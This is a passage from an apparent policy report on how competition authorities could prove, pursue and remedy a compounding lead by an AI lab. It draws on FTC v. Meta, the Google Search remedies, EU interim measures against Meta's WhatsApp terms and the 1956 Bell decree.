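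An enforcer must also show that the leader's power lasts. Epoch AI found that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A judge who saw that record would find it difficult to call any one lab's position secure. But a lab can overtake its own model, so a change of model is not always a change of lab, and frequent swaps among three or four labs would not show that a newcomer could join them. The count also covers only models that outsiders can test, so one lab could have had the best internal model throughout. If a lead did begin to compound, the data should show longer stays at the top and the same lab repeatedly replacing its own model.

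Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks markets like this one are contestable, meaning that a leader has to behave as if it could lose its place at any time. He argues that leaders in digital markets tend to fall suddenly. Nokia's Symbian system ran 37 per cent of the world's smartphones in early 2009 and 4 per cent five years later, after Google gave Android away to phone makers. Open-weight models could do the same to closed ones. He adds that models can specialise by industry or task, which makes it harder for one supplier to take the whole market, and that market shares change quickly this early in a market's life.

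Nokia is a mixed example, because it had led mobile phones for about a decade before it fell. Competition law can act on a monopoly that lasts ten years, even if it is bound to end. The comparison with Android depends on someone continuing to release strong models for free, and Stanford HAI's figures show open models falling further behind the best closed ones. Barnett also reports an estimate that DeepSeek's development and infrastructure cost about $500 million, a hundred times the figure for its famous training run. He argues from this that new labs need money from the big cloud companies and that enforcers should not get in the way. But the estimate also suggests that few firms could enter the market if a leader raised its prices.

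His strongest evidence describes an industry where the research loop does not yet sustain itself. He is probably right about that industry, and an enforcer who claimed today that a lab dominated model access would probably lose. But the evidence cannot show whether turnover would continue if one lab's research began to speed itself up.

### FTC v. Meta

The closest recent attempt to prove a monopoly in a fast-changing technology market failed. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020, alleging that it had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge Boasberg dismissed the first complaint because the FTC had not backed its claim of a monopoly with facts, but he allowed a revised one. After a trial of more than six weeks in 2025, he ruled for Meta that November.

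The FTC's proposed market was "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. It contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta said that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. By the time of the trial, looking at friends' posts made up only 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest went on short videos from strangers, which looked almost identical on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

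Boasberg relied most on evidence of what people did when an app became costly or disappeared:

- John List, an economist working for Meta, ran an experiment with 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They moved time to TikTok and YouTube at more than twice the rate their earlier habits would predict.
- When Meta's apps went down for several hours in 2021, TikTok gained the most time and YouTube came second. Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's closest competitor, gained less than a third as much as TikTok.
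- India banned TikTok in 2020. Nine months later Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, while use in a comparison group built from other countries had not changed.
- TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, and Americans used Instagram at least 58 per cent more than on earlier weekends.

He admitted that none of this evidence was the 5 per cent test, since an outage removes a product altogether. But all of it suggested that people treated TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for Meta's apps. Meta had also spent about $4 billion in a year on its copy of TikTok's videos, and the FTC had offered no measurements of its own on switching. With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time people spent. Without YouTube it had 54 per cent, which was still too little to prove dominance and was falling.

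An enforcer could collect similar evidence about AI. When a lab's service fails for an afternoon, companies that route requests among several models have records of where those requests went instead. OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor would have been a useful experiment if OpenAI had carried it out. An enforcer couldn't study a lab's internal model this way, because no outsider would notice if it stopped working.

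The date for which Boasberg assessed Meta's power mattered as much as the market. He accepted that personal social networking might once have been a separate market, perhaps even when the FTC sued. But the FTC had sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so he held that it had to prove monopoly power at the time of the trial. *A Very Heraclitean and Schumpeterian Decision* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, praises him for judging the market as it stood and criticises the FTC for treating it as unchanged for over a decade.

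Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) points out that this rule comes from the wording of section 13(b), so it does not apply to the Justice Department or to private plaintiffs. The department sues under the Sherman Act, which gives courts power to "prevent and restrain" violations, and a company that claims damages is suing over past harm. The FTC could also bring a case before its own administrative judges, under a provision that covers a firm that "has been or is" competing unfairly. But none of them could entirely ignore whether the company is dominant now. Boasberg cited a 1920 decision against the Justice Department in which the Supreme Court considered the power U.S. Steel had at that time, not the power it once had. A judge is also unlikely to break up a company over power it has lost.

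The rule would matter most to a lab with a temporary lead. With a new top model every seven weeks or so, the lab leading on the day of the complaint would probably have been overtaken by the trial. If the lead compounded, the evidence of power would be stronger at trial than when the case began, but the harm would be greater too.

The FTC has appealed, and the appeals court in Washington has scheduled the argument for January, the same month as Google's. Appeals judges decide for themselves what section 13(b) means, but they overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, and the boundary of a market is mostly a finding of fact. The FTC therefore has a better chance of reversing the ruling on timing than the finding that TikTok competes with Meta. If it won on timing alone, a court would still have to decide whether Meta had a monopoly in some earlier year.

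### Attempted monopolisation

Section 2 of the Sherman Act also covers attempts to monopolise, so an American enforcer need not wait until a lab has a monopoly. In Spectrum Sports (1993), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove exclusionary conduct, a specific intent to monopolise, and a dangerous probability of success. The lower courts had let the jury infer that probability from unfair conduct alone, but the Supreme Court required evidence about the market and the defendant's power in it.

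A claim of attempted monopolization can succeed with a lower market share than a claim of completed monopoly. One federal appeals court suggested in 1992 that judges should reject attempt claims against firms with under 30 per cent, usually reject them between 30 and 50, and allow them above 50 if the plaintiff proves the rest. In the example of the two ways to count a lab's work, the leader would probably escape an attempt claim if its share were a third of sales, but might not if its share were half of all work.

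In a claim of attempted monopolization, a compounding lead could help to prove a dangerous probability of monopoly power, since it suggests that the leader's market share will grow. If a lab told investors that nobody would be able to catch up, that would be useful evidence of the probability. It might also help to prove intent, although wanting to beat everyone is not enough. An attempt claim would also fit section 13(b) better than the claim against Meta did, because an attempt is itself a present violation.

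An enforcer that proved dominance would still need to show an exclusionary act, such as cutting off rivals' supply of chips, so a lab that led only by doing better research would not be liable.

### Proving the loop

To show that a lead will last, an enforcer would want evidence that the leader's models are speeding up its research, and by how much. Most of the available evidence comes from the labs, such as Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for the work that Claude leads. American courts let a party use its opponent's statements as evidence against it, so an enforcer could use such a figure in court.

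A judge would then ask what the figure measured. Boasberg asked this when the FTC cited surveys showing that people's opinion of Facebook had worsened as evidence that the product had too. Meta's head of research testified that the scores mostly reflected news coverage, and internal documents showed that the company gave them little weight. Boasberg accepted time spent as the best measure of market share partly because the companies used it themselves. Anthropic could similarly argue that its index does not measure speed. That argument would be weaker if managers had used the index to decide how many people to hire or how many chips to buy.

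Labs now have a reason to publish high figures, which impress customers and investors. If a competition authority began to cite those figures, a lab would have reason to choose a more modest definition or stop publishing. Nobody outside the labs keeps a regular series that would show such a change. Each lab also defines its measures differently, so nobody can yet use them to compare a leader with a follower.

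An enforcer could ask for the raw records, but there would be too many to read. If the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform ran around the clock, they would produce 720,000 hours of activity a day. Even at one minute per hour of activity, checking it all would take 1,500 people working eight-hour days. The enforcer would have to sample the records or search them with AI, and the lab's lawyers would challenge either method. The people best able to interpret the results mostly work for the labs or have already taken public positions on the labs. In the Meta case, Boasberg doubted the objectivity of the FTC's main economist, Scott Hemphill, who had urged the agency to investigate before it hired him.

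Competition authorities do have the power to get better evidence. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions or file reports without suspecting them of wrongdoing. The FTC used such orders for its staff study of cloud companies' deals with AI labs, which came out about a year after it sent them. It could also use Section 6(b) to make every leading lab report the same measures, defined the same way, each year. It tried something similar in the 1970s, when it made several hundred large manufacturers report sales and profits for each line of business. The companies sued, and an appeals court upheld the programme in 1978, but the FTC collected only four years of data. A programme for labs would be much smaller, and if it covered fewer than ten companies, the FTC would not need the White House clearance that federal law requires for larger surveys.

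In Europe, the Commission can demand information by formal decision and fine a company up to 1 per cent of its turnover for a misleading answer. It has to explain what it suspects, and in 2016 the Court of Justice annulled demands to several cement makers because the Commission had been too vague. The Commission might struggle to name a suspected offence by a lab that had only done good research. It can avoid that problem by opening an inquiry into a whole sector, which requires only signs that competition may not be working. Britain's CMA needs reasonable grounds for suspicion in an ordinary case under the Competition Act.

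The CMA has a more unusual power under its newer digital markets law, which mainly concerns firms it has singled out for special rules. It can require a company to run a specified test. It could, for example, require a lab to give some research teams the best internal model and others an older one, then compare their progress. This would measure almost directly how much a better model speeds up research. The lab would object that the test slowed its research. The result might also exaggerate the model's value, because people used to working with a strong model may do worse without it than they did before they had it.

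## Could a case finish in time to matter?

Even with evidence like that, an enforcer would still have to win its case. Most of the big monopoly cases against technology and telephone companies have taken longer than a lab needs to train several generations of models. The table gives the main dates for six of these cases. It counts the European case from the day the Commission formally opened it.

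| Case | Complaint | Liability | Remedy | Last appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | None; the government dropped the case in January 1982 | None | None |
| AT&T | November 1974 | None; the parties settled in January 1982 | Break-up, approved August 1982 and carried out January 1984 | Early 1983 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | Break-up order of June 2000, overturned in 2001; rules on conduct, November 2002 | June 2004 |
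| Google Shopping (EU) | November 2010 | June 2017 | Fine of €2.42 billion and an order to treat rivals equally, June 2017 | September 2024 |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | None; Meta won in November 2025 | None | Argument in January 2027 |
| Google Search | October 2020 | August 2024 | December 2025 | Argument in January 2027 |

These dates leave out the investigations before each complaint, which often add a year or more.

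The Google Search case took 62 months from complaint to judgment. Judge Amit Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), issued with the judgment, describes a "five-year-long litigation" in which the two sides agreed on little. They spent three months arguing over how to turn his September ruling on remedies into an order.

The judgment changed little at first. Most of it took effect on 3 February 2026 and runs for six years, according to PPC Land (2026). By late May Google still had not had to give rivals any data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* explains that the committee overseeing the work had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified. The two sides also dispute how to carry out the order, and Google accuses enforcers of demanding more than the judge intended,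 according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Koenig (2026), in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for argument as early as 9 December, but the court chose January. The same court took four months to rule after hearing Microsoft's appeal in 2001. At that pace it would decide Google's in about May 2027, more than six and a half years after the complaint, and the loser could then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

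ChatGPT appeared two years after the government sued Google. Judge Mehta responded by letting AI companies benefit from the remedies, so a court can adapt an order to a market that has changed since the case began. But this gave Google another ground for appeal, and it now argues that products like ChatGPT did not exist at the time of the conduct.

The appeals judges in Microsoft worried about the same problem in 2001. They ruled just over six years after the first conduct in the complaint, and wrote that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". They expected firms and products to have changed by the time any court could rule, which would make it hard to design a remedy. They still thought such cases worth bringing, because a ruling clarifies what other companies may do and the threat of damages deters them. The ruling came too late for Netscape, whose browser Microsoft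 had set out to crush. AOL had bought Netscape in 1999, and Microsoft paid AOL's parent $750 million in 2003 to settle a claim over the browser, which by then had few users left.

The IBM case lasted so long that the computer market changed before it ended. The trial alone ran for more than six years. In August 1981 IBM launched its personal computer, a kind of machine that nobody sold when the government sued over mainframes, and five months later the Justice Department dropped the case as "without merit". The lawsuit may still have had some effect. IBM began to price its software separately in 1969, which gave independent software companies room to grow, and some historians think the threat of the lawsuit helped push it to do so. A leading AI lab might likewise drop a legally risky contract term as soon as it received a complaint.

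### A lead measured against a lawsuit

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when the enforcer sues, meaning that the follower, at its current pace, would need three months to reach the leader's present level. Suppose also that the lead then either doubles or halves every year. After *t* months it is 3 × 2^(*t*/12) months if it doubles and 3 ÷ 2^(*t*/12) months if it halves.

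| Time from complaint to judgment | Lead if it doubles every year | Lead if it halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 62 months, as in Google Search | about 108 months | under 3 days |
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |

After 62 months, a doubling lead is about nine years. The follower would need more than nine years to match what the leader had done in five, so an order to end a few bad contracts would come far too late. A halving lead would be gone, and the court would be fixing a problem that no longer existed. A 12-month procedure would work much better in both cases. A doubling lead would then be six months, and the follower might still catch up with some help. A halving lead would be one and a half months, and the enforcer could drop the case without having lost much.

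The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If the lead doubled every four months, it would reach 24 months within a year, so even the quick procedure would be slow. If it grew by only 10 per cent a year, it would be about five months after 62 months, and an ordinary lawsuit would still be worth finishing. Nobody has measured how fast a lab's lead grows, or shown that it grows at a steady rate. A follower might make a breakthrough, or the leader might run short of chips.

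The calculation also treats the whole lead as something a judgment could undo, whereas a court would normally act only on the part that came from unlawful conduct. It leaves out the investigation, the appeals, the time a remedy takes to work, and anything the leader does differently because it is being sued. Most of these omissions make the 62-month case look more useful than it would be, though the last could make it look less useful.

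### Preliminary injunctions in the United States

An American judge can order a company to do or stop doing something before trial. Under the usual test, from Winter (2008), the party asking must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm in the meantime that a later judgment could not repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The FTC has a slightly easier task under section 13(b), because it need not show irreparable harm and the judge weighs its chance of winning against the interests at stake.

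Judges grant interim orders quite often against mergers, where the order simply keeps the two companies separate until the case is over. They grant them much less often in monopoly cases, because the order has to set out how the company should behave in the meantime, and several such orders have been overturned on appeal. In October 1997 the Justice Department complained that Microsoft was breaking an earlier settlement by making computer makers take its browser along with Windows 95. Within two months, a judge ordered Microsoft to stop. The appeals court reversed the order the following June, because the judge had not given Microsoft proper notice and had probably misread the settlement.

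A dispute between Intergraph and Intel is closer to what a follower would face. Intergraph built workstations around Intel's chips and relied on technical information that Intel shared in advance. Intel stopped sharing it after the two companies disagreed over patents. Intergraph sued, and five months later, in April 1998, a federal judge in Alabama ordered Intel to resume. The appeals court cancelled the order in November 1999, reasoning that Intergraph was unlikely to prove a violation because Intel did not compete with it in the markets at issue.

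Intergraph lost the appeal, but it had kept its supply for 19 months. A coding company that a dominant lab had cut off would welcome a similar reprieve, even if it eventually lost. It would have a harder time getting an injunction today, because the Supreme Court narrowed the duty to deal with rivals in Trinko, six years after the Alabama judge ruled. It would also have to put up security to cover the defendant's losses in case the injunction turned out to be a mistake, and a leading lab could claim very large losses. The federal government does not have to put up security.

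A judge can also bring the trial forward. When the Justice Department sued Microsoft again in May 1998 and asked for another injunction, the judge combined the request with the trial, which opened that October. He did not rule on liability until April 2000. The department's separate case over Google's advertising technology, filed in a Virginia court known for moving quickly, took about 27 months to reach a liability ruling. That is less than half of the 62 months in Google Search, but the 27 months exclude the remedy.

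An enforcer could not get a preliminary injunction against a lab that had only done better research, because it would have no clear violation to allege and could not show that its case would probably succeed. Exclusive contracts for chips would be a good target. A judge could suspend the clauses that stop a supplier from serving other labs, and restore them if the enforcer later lost.

### Interim measures in Europe

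The European Commission can impose interim measures without going to a judge. It must find an infringement "at first sight" and show that, without urgent action, competition would suffer serious and irreparable harm. The Commission has used the power only twice under its current rules, which date from 2003. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) calls it one of the Commission's strongest tools and says it has historically been underused.

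The Commission first used this power in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. It suspected that Broadcom was pushing makers of television boxes and modems to buy almost all their chips from it. Less than four months after opening the case, the Commission ordered Broadcom to suspend the terms in its contracts with six manufacturers. A year later it closed the case in return for promises from Broadcom about its future contracts. As Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains, the decision also established that the Commission may act against harm that builds up gradually as a market develops. A compounding lead would cause harm of this kind.

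The other order concerns AI. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to ban general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, but kept its own assistant, Meta AI. The ban applied from 15 January 2026 to assistants already on the service. In March, after the Commission set out its objections, Meta let rivals back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

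On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. If Meta disobeys, it risks daily penalties and fines of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or June 2029 at the latest. Ribera's reasons were much like those of the American judges in 2001. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), she argued that acting only at the end of the case could be too late because the market "could have tipped".

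The Commission took about six months from opening the case to making the order, far less than in any of the cases in the table. By then, assistants that had relied on free access had gone without it for nearly five months. Italy's competition authority moved faster. It imposed its own interim measures in December 2025, before the ban reached existing services, so the Commission left Italy out of its case, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. Turkey's authority went beyond nominal access by requiring terms that would not make the service "practically or economically unviable" for rivals, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*.

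Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta calls the Commission's order "regulatory overreach" and complains that OpenAI and other very large companies will get for free a product that European businesses pay for. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The court has not yet ruled, and an appeal does not by itself suspend an order. The Commission has since published the full decision, which rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

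The Commission had two advantages in this case that it would lack against a leading lab. First, it accused Meta of dominating messaging, where WhatsApp's position is old and easy to document, so it did not have to prove that anyone dominated AI. Second, Ribera stressed that Meta only had to "go back to what they were doing". A lab that had never let anyone use its internal model would have no earlier terms to restore.

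An older case suggests that the EU courts would suspend a more demanding interim order. IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, had divided Germany into 1,860 districts, and drug companies had grown used to receiving figures in that form. In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS to license the scheme to its competitors as an interim measure. The president of the court now called the General Court suspended the order within months, partly because the Commission's reading of the law on refusals to license was open to serious dispute and a licence might do IMS harm that a later judgment could not undo. The Commission withdrew the order in 2003. Both problems would be greater with an interim order to license a lab's training methods.

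Interim measures have worked well in France lately. In July 2026 the French authority ordered Meta to negotiate payments with press publishers, and the Paris Court of Appeal rejected Meta's challenge on 29 October, according to bdnews24's *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026). The court needed to find only that Meta's practices "may constitute" an abuse. The Commission can also move fast under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which does not require it to prove an abuse. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes how the Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must share with rivals and finished them in July.

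A European authority can therefore intervene before it has proved its case, but it still has to identify an act that looks like an abuse. When the Commission froze WhatsApp's terms, it froze what was hurting rivals. But an order freezing a lab's contracts would not stop the lab's agents from doing research, so the gap between leader and follower would keep changing.

### Britain

The CMA has the lowest threshold of the three. It can order interim measures once it has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement and thinks it must act urgently to prevent significant damage to a person or group, or to protect the public interest. Until 2014 the damage had to be "serious, irreparable", and Parliament lowered that standard because the power was hardly ever used.

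British authorities have rarely used this power, and one attempt went badly. In February 2006 the Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, stopped the London Metal Exchange from extending the trading hours of its electronic platform. A smaller platform had complained that it would lose its customers. The office withdrew the order in May after seeing more evidence. For nearly three months it had prevented a large company from offering a longer service, which illustrates the risk of acting on suspicion against a firm that is improving its product.

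A follower could also go to court itself. In England a claimant seeking a temporary injunction needs to show only that there is a serious question to be tried. The judge then considers which side's losses would be harder to repair. In 2013 the High Court used this test to stop Barclays from closing the account of Dahabshiil, a money-transfer company that had accused the bank of abusing a dominant position. The two sides settled before trial. A company that depended on a dominant lab's interface could make a similar claim, and might get a ruling on the injunction within weeks. Like an American plaintiff, it would usually have to promise to cover the lab's losses from the injunction if the lab won at trial.

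For a lab that was simply ahead, even the British threshold is too high, because the CMA would have no abuse to suspect.

### Settlements

A settlement is the only tool that does not legally require a violation, because the company agrees to it. It can also go further than a judgment. The AT&T break-up was the largest remedy in American antitrust history, and no court had ruled that AT&T broke the law. On 8 January 1982, the company agreed to give up its local telephone businesses. The Justice Department dropped the IBM case the same day.

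European law explicitly lets the Commission close a case by making a company's promises binding, without deciding whether the company committed an abuse. In Alrosa (2010), a case about the diamond trade, the Court of Justice held that companies offering such promises accept that they may go beyond what the Commission could have ordered.

The difficulty is getting a leading lab to agree. AT&T settled because it was losing. Four months earlier, the trial judge had refused to dismiss the case and had written that the evidence so far showed AT&T breaking the law in several ways over many years. Broadcom made its promises while under an interim order. An enforcer with no violation to point to could threaten a lab only with publicity and legal bills.

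A compounding lead also makes delay more valuable to the leader. In the example above, a lab that spun out negotiations for a year would double its lead, and by the end it might be able to accept almost any settlement that left its research alone. It would probably give up exclusive contracts or restrictive licence terms fairly early, since it would need them less each month, but it would hold out over the internal model. So a quick settlement would probably deal with the acts that contributed least to the lead.

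### The risk of acting too early

Intervening quickly does harm if the lead would have faded anyway. With a new model taking first place about every seven weeks, an authority that had intervened against each leader since 2024 would have been wrong nearly every time. It would have burdened a company for a position it was about to lose, and possibly discouraged the next company from trying to win it.

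Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at Chicago and later a federal judge, made a general argument of this kind in 1984. He argued that courts should prefer to err by doing too little, because wrongly letting a monopolist off corrects itself as high profits attract competitors, while a precedent that wrongly condemns useful conduct lasts. This is a good argument for markets where leads fade. But if the leader's research sustained itself, the competitors attracted by its profits could not catch up, and the mistake of letting it off would never correct itself. Temporary orders also weaken the other half of his argument, because they set much less precedent than final judgments do.

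Early on, an enforcer could not tell whether a lead was growing or shrinking. Three months after the complaint, the same three-month lead would be about 3.6 months if it were doubling every year and about 2.5 if it were halving. Labs release models at irregular intervals, so a one-month difference could come from release dates alone. After a year, the lead would be 6 months in the first case and 1.5 in the second, a difference that is much easier to detect. If the lead had grown, the enforcer would then have a better case for acting, but the follower would be further behind.

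The choice is easier for orders that an authority can reverse. If it suspends an exclusive chip contract and the lead then fades, the leader has lost some guaranteed supply for a year. If it makes a cloud company keep serving a rival lab, it can later let the company stop. Present evidence suggests that research by AI does not yet sustain itself, so an enforcer who acted now would probably be targeting a lead that was going to shrink, but with orders like these that mistake would do fairly little harm. An order making a lab reveal how it trains its models can't be undone in the same way, because the followers would keep the knowledge even if a court later overturned the order.

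## Could rivals be given access to the leader's automated research?

An order to share research would be hard to reverse, but it would reduce the leader's advantage, while an order to end a few anticompetitive contracts might barely reduce it. An authority would normally have to prove an unlawful act first, then choose what the leader must share.

### What could be opened

A leading lab holds at least six things that a follower would want. The times in the table are rough guesses based on how often labs replace their models.

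| What the leader shares | What a follower gains | How fast it goes stale | Who could check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface to a released model | Help with its own research, including work that the lab's terms now forbid | Weeks or months, unless the order covers later models | Testers who compare the answers with those ordinary customers get | The follower copies the model by distillation |
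| Interface to an internal model | The same research help as the leader's staff | Weeks or months | Inspectors inside the lab | The leader sees the follower's research plans |
| Model weights (trained parameters) | A model to run, study and retrain on its own chips | Months | Engineers who test the delivered copy | Thieves have more copies to steal, and nobody can recall them |
| Research methods and results | A way past experiments that failed | Months for training recipes, years for basic ideas | Engineers who try to reproduce the results | The leader buries the useful results among trivial ones |
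| Training data and logs | Practice material for its own models and agents | Slowly for data, quickly for logs | Auditors who sample the records | Customers' private information leaks |
| Computing power | More experiments | Over several years, as chips age | Anyone who can read a meter | The follower comes to depend on its rival's data centres |

An order to give rivals access to a released model would change the least, because they can usually buy access already. It would mainly cancel terms that forbid customers from building competing models, and stop the lab from serving rivals a slower or weaker version.

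Access to the internal model would do more to slow a compounding lead. If both labs' researchers used the same model, it would speed up their work by a similar amount. The leader would still have better methods and perhaps more chips, but its better model would no longer widen the gap. But the follower would be sending its research code through a competitor's computers. A neutral cloud company could run the model instead, if the leader trusted it with the weights. Companies that want Google's search data have faced a milder version of this problem, because they must submit information to the committee that oversees the sharing. Koenig (2026), in *Judge Limits Google's Access To Search Rival's Data*, reports that the judge stopped Google from seeing all of it.

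A single copy of the weights would help for a shorter time. Suppose a follower that is a year behind receives the leader's internal model today. It can use the model for research at once, but the weights do not show how the leader trained it. If the leader moves to a new internal model three months later, the follower is behind again, though by less than before. A regular supply of new weights would solve that problem, but the leader would have to give away its main asset every few months.

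Access to the leader's research methods could save a follower the most money, since most of a lab's research compute seems to go toward finding out what works. Logs of the leader's research agents would also help, because each one records a research problem, the attempts to solve it and the outcome, which a follower could use to train its own research agents by reinforcement learning.

An order to share computing power would slow the leader as well as help the follower, because two labs can't use the same chip at the same moment. It would therefore set the leader back more than an order to share information of equal value, which both labs could use at once.

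### What Google has to share

The Google Search judgment of December 2025 is the best recent example of an access remedy. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. He held that a remedy should take away the "fruits" of a violation, and Google's exclusive contracts had given it far more search data than its rivals had.

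Google must supply two sets of data to companies that qualify, charging only the extra cost of providing them. The first is a one-time snapshot of data about its web index, which lists pages, marks duplicates, and gives each page's spam score and the dates when Google first saw and last visited it. The second, which Google must supply at least twice, records users' searches and how they responded to the results. Google uses these records to build two of its ranking systems.

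The judgment also requires Google to syndicate its search results and text advertisements to rivals, which show them to their own users. Each licence lasts five years. In the first year a rival may use Google's results for up to 40 per cent of its queries, and the cap then falls to encourage the rival to build its own search system, according to FindLaw. Mehta chose five years partly because potential recipients had testified that it would be long enough. He noted that Brave, a small search company, had come to rely entirely on its own index within about two years.

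To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to compete. It must prove all this again every year. The Justice Department and the states decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee. AI companies can qualify if one of their product's main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics. Google objected that chatbots had played no part in the findings against it. Mehta replied that chatbots now do much of what a search engine does, and that Google must not extend its dominance to them.

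Mehta did not require Google to disclose its algorithms, ranking signals or trained models, which are the things that most resemble an internal model. Badini (2025) notes in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* that recipients may not train language models on the syndicated results. Mehta also refused to order Google to share advertising data, because the government had not shown how this would increase competition. An enforcer seeking an AI lab's training methods would need to prove a violation and show that those particular methods would help followers compete.

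A falling cap suits search better than it would suit automated research. A search company can build its own index while it borrows Google's results, and the web does not get harder to index because Google is ahead. But if a lead is compounding, the leader's model improves faster than the follower's. A follower that had to reduce its use of the leader's model each year could end up further behind than when it started.

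### How much Google had delivered by late 2026

Most of the judgment took effect in February 2026 and runs for six years. In January, Google asked the judge to suspend the sharing during its appeal. He refused for the time being in May, because sharing was at least months away and Google faced no immediate harm. According to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*, the enforcers hoped to start the sharing in the autumn or winter. They must give 45 days' notice, after which Google can ask again for a suspension.

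The technical committee had only three of its five members in May. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) relays reports that Google haggled over the members' pay and suggested making the work part-time. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge was worried that the preparations were still taking too long, according to *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026). No rival appears to have received any data or results by then.

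Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that the committee told the judge in mid-November that Google could share results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", in which a model bases its answers on material it has looked up. Grounding is probably the use AI companies would want most, so the committee's solution may make sharing possible by making it less valuable.

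About ten months passed between February and late November. At the recent rate of one change every seven weeks, the top AI model would change about six times in that period, so an order naming a particular model would have been out of date before anyone received it. Mehta did guard against one kind of delay. Google wanted every syndication licence to end with the judgment, but DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search company, warned that Google could then use up the licence term by prolonging negotiations. Mehta made each licence run for five years from the day it is signed. An order against a lab could likewise count its term from the first working delivery.

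Sharma does not expect the judgment's limits on Google's contracts to achieve much, since Google can still outbid everyone for default positions. He has more hope for data sharing and syndication. These supply only a small part of what a search company needs, and he thinks they can work only if the data is recent and the terms are flexible. A Google competitor helped fund the research behind his article, but his point about fresh data would apply even more strongly to a lab's training methods.

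Europe has chosen to give rivals fresher data under its Digital Markets Act. From January 2027, rival search engines and qualifying AI chatbots will be able to license Google's daily search records for five years at prices based on cost. Google tried to have most unique queries filtered out but failed (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Recipients will have to pass independent audits, and *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe* (Southern, 2026) sets out Google's eligibility rules. DuckDuckGo complains that nobody outside Google will audit Google's figures on costs and filtering (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). A leading lab that reported on its own compliance would have the same advantage.

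### Bell Labs and the 1956 decree

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T's Bell System, which ran most American telephones. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to stop Bell from excluding other makers of telephone equipment. A January 1956 settlement did not break up the company, but kept it out of most business other than telecommunications. It also required Bell to license its existing patents, about 7,800 of them, free of charge to almost any American company. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

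*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer, 2020) measured the decree's effect on follow-on invention by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. It compared each Bell patent with patents from the same year and technical field that had received as many citations before the lawsuit. If the decree had done nothing, the two groups should have continued to be cited about equally after 1956.

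Bell's patents gained about 17 per cent more citations over the first five years, mostly from young and small companies. Citations are an imperfect measure, since a company that no longer fears a demand for royalties may cite more openly. The study found gains only outside telecommunications, even though telecommunications was the market the government had sued over. Bell still bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, and stopped customers from attaching other makers' devices to its network, so a company that used Bell's patents to build a better telephone exchange had almost nobody to sell it to.

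The same could happen in AI. If followers received a leader's methods while exclusive contracts still kept them from chips or customers, the methods would do them little good. Companies using AI for something else, such as designing drugs, might gain instead, which would be a benefit but would not help followers catch the leader.

Bell's research was also easier to share than an AI lab's. Patents publicly describe inventions, so the decree mainly gave other companies permission to use what they could already read. AI labs keep much of their research secret. An order for free use of a lab's patents would not reveal those secrets, and if a court ordered the lab to reveal them, someone would have to check that it had revealed everything.

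### Microsoft's protocols

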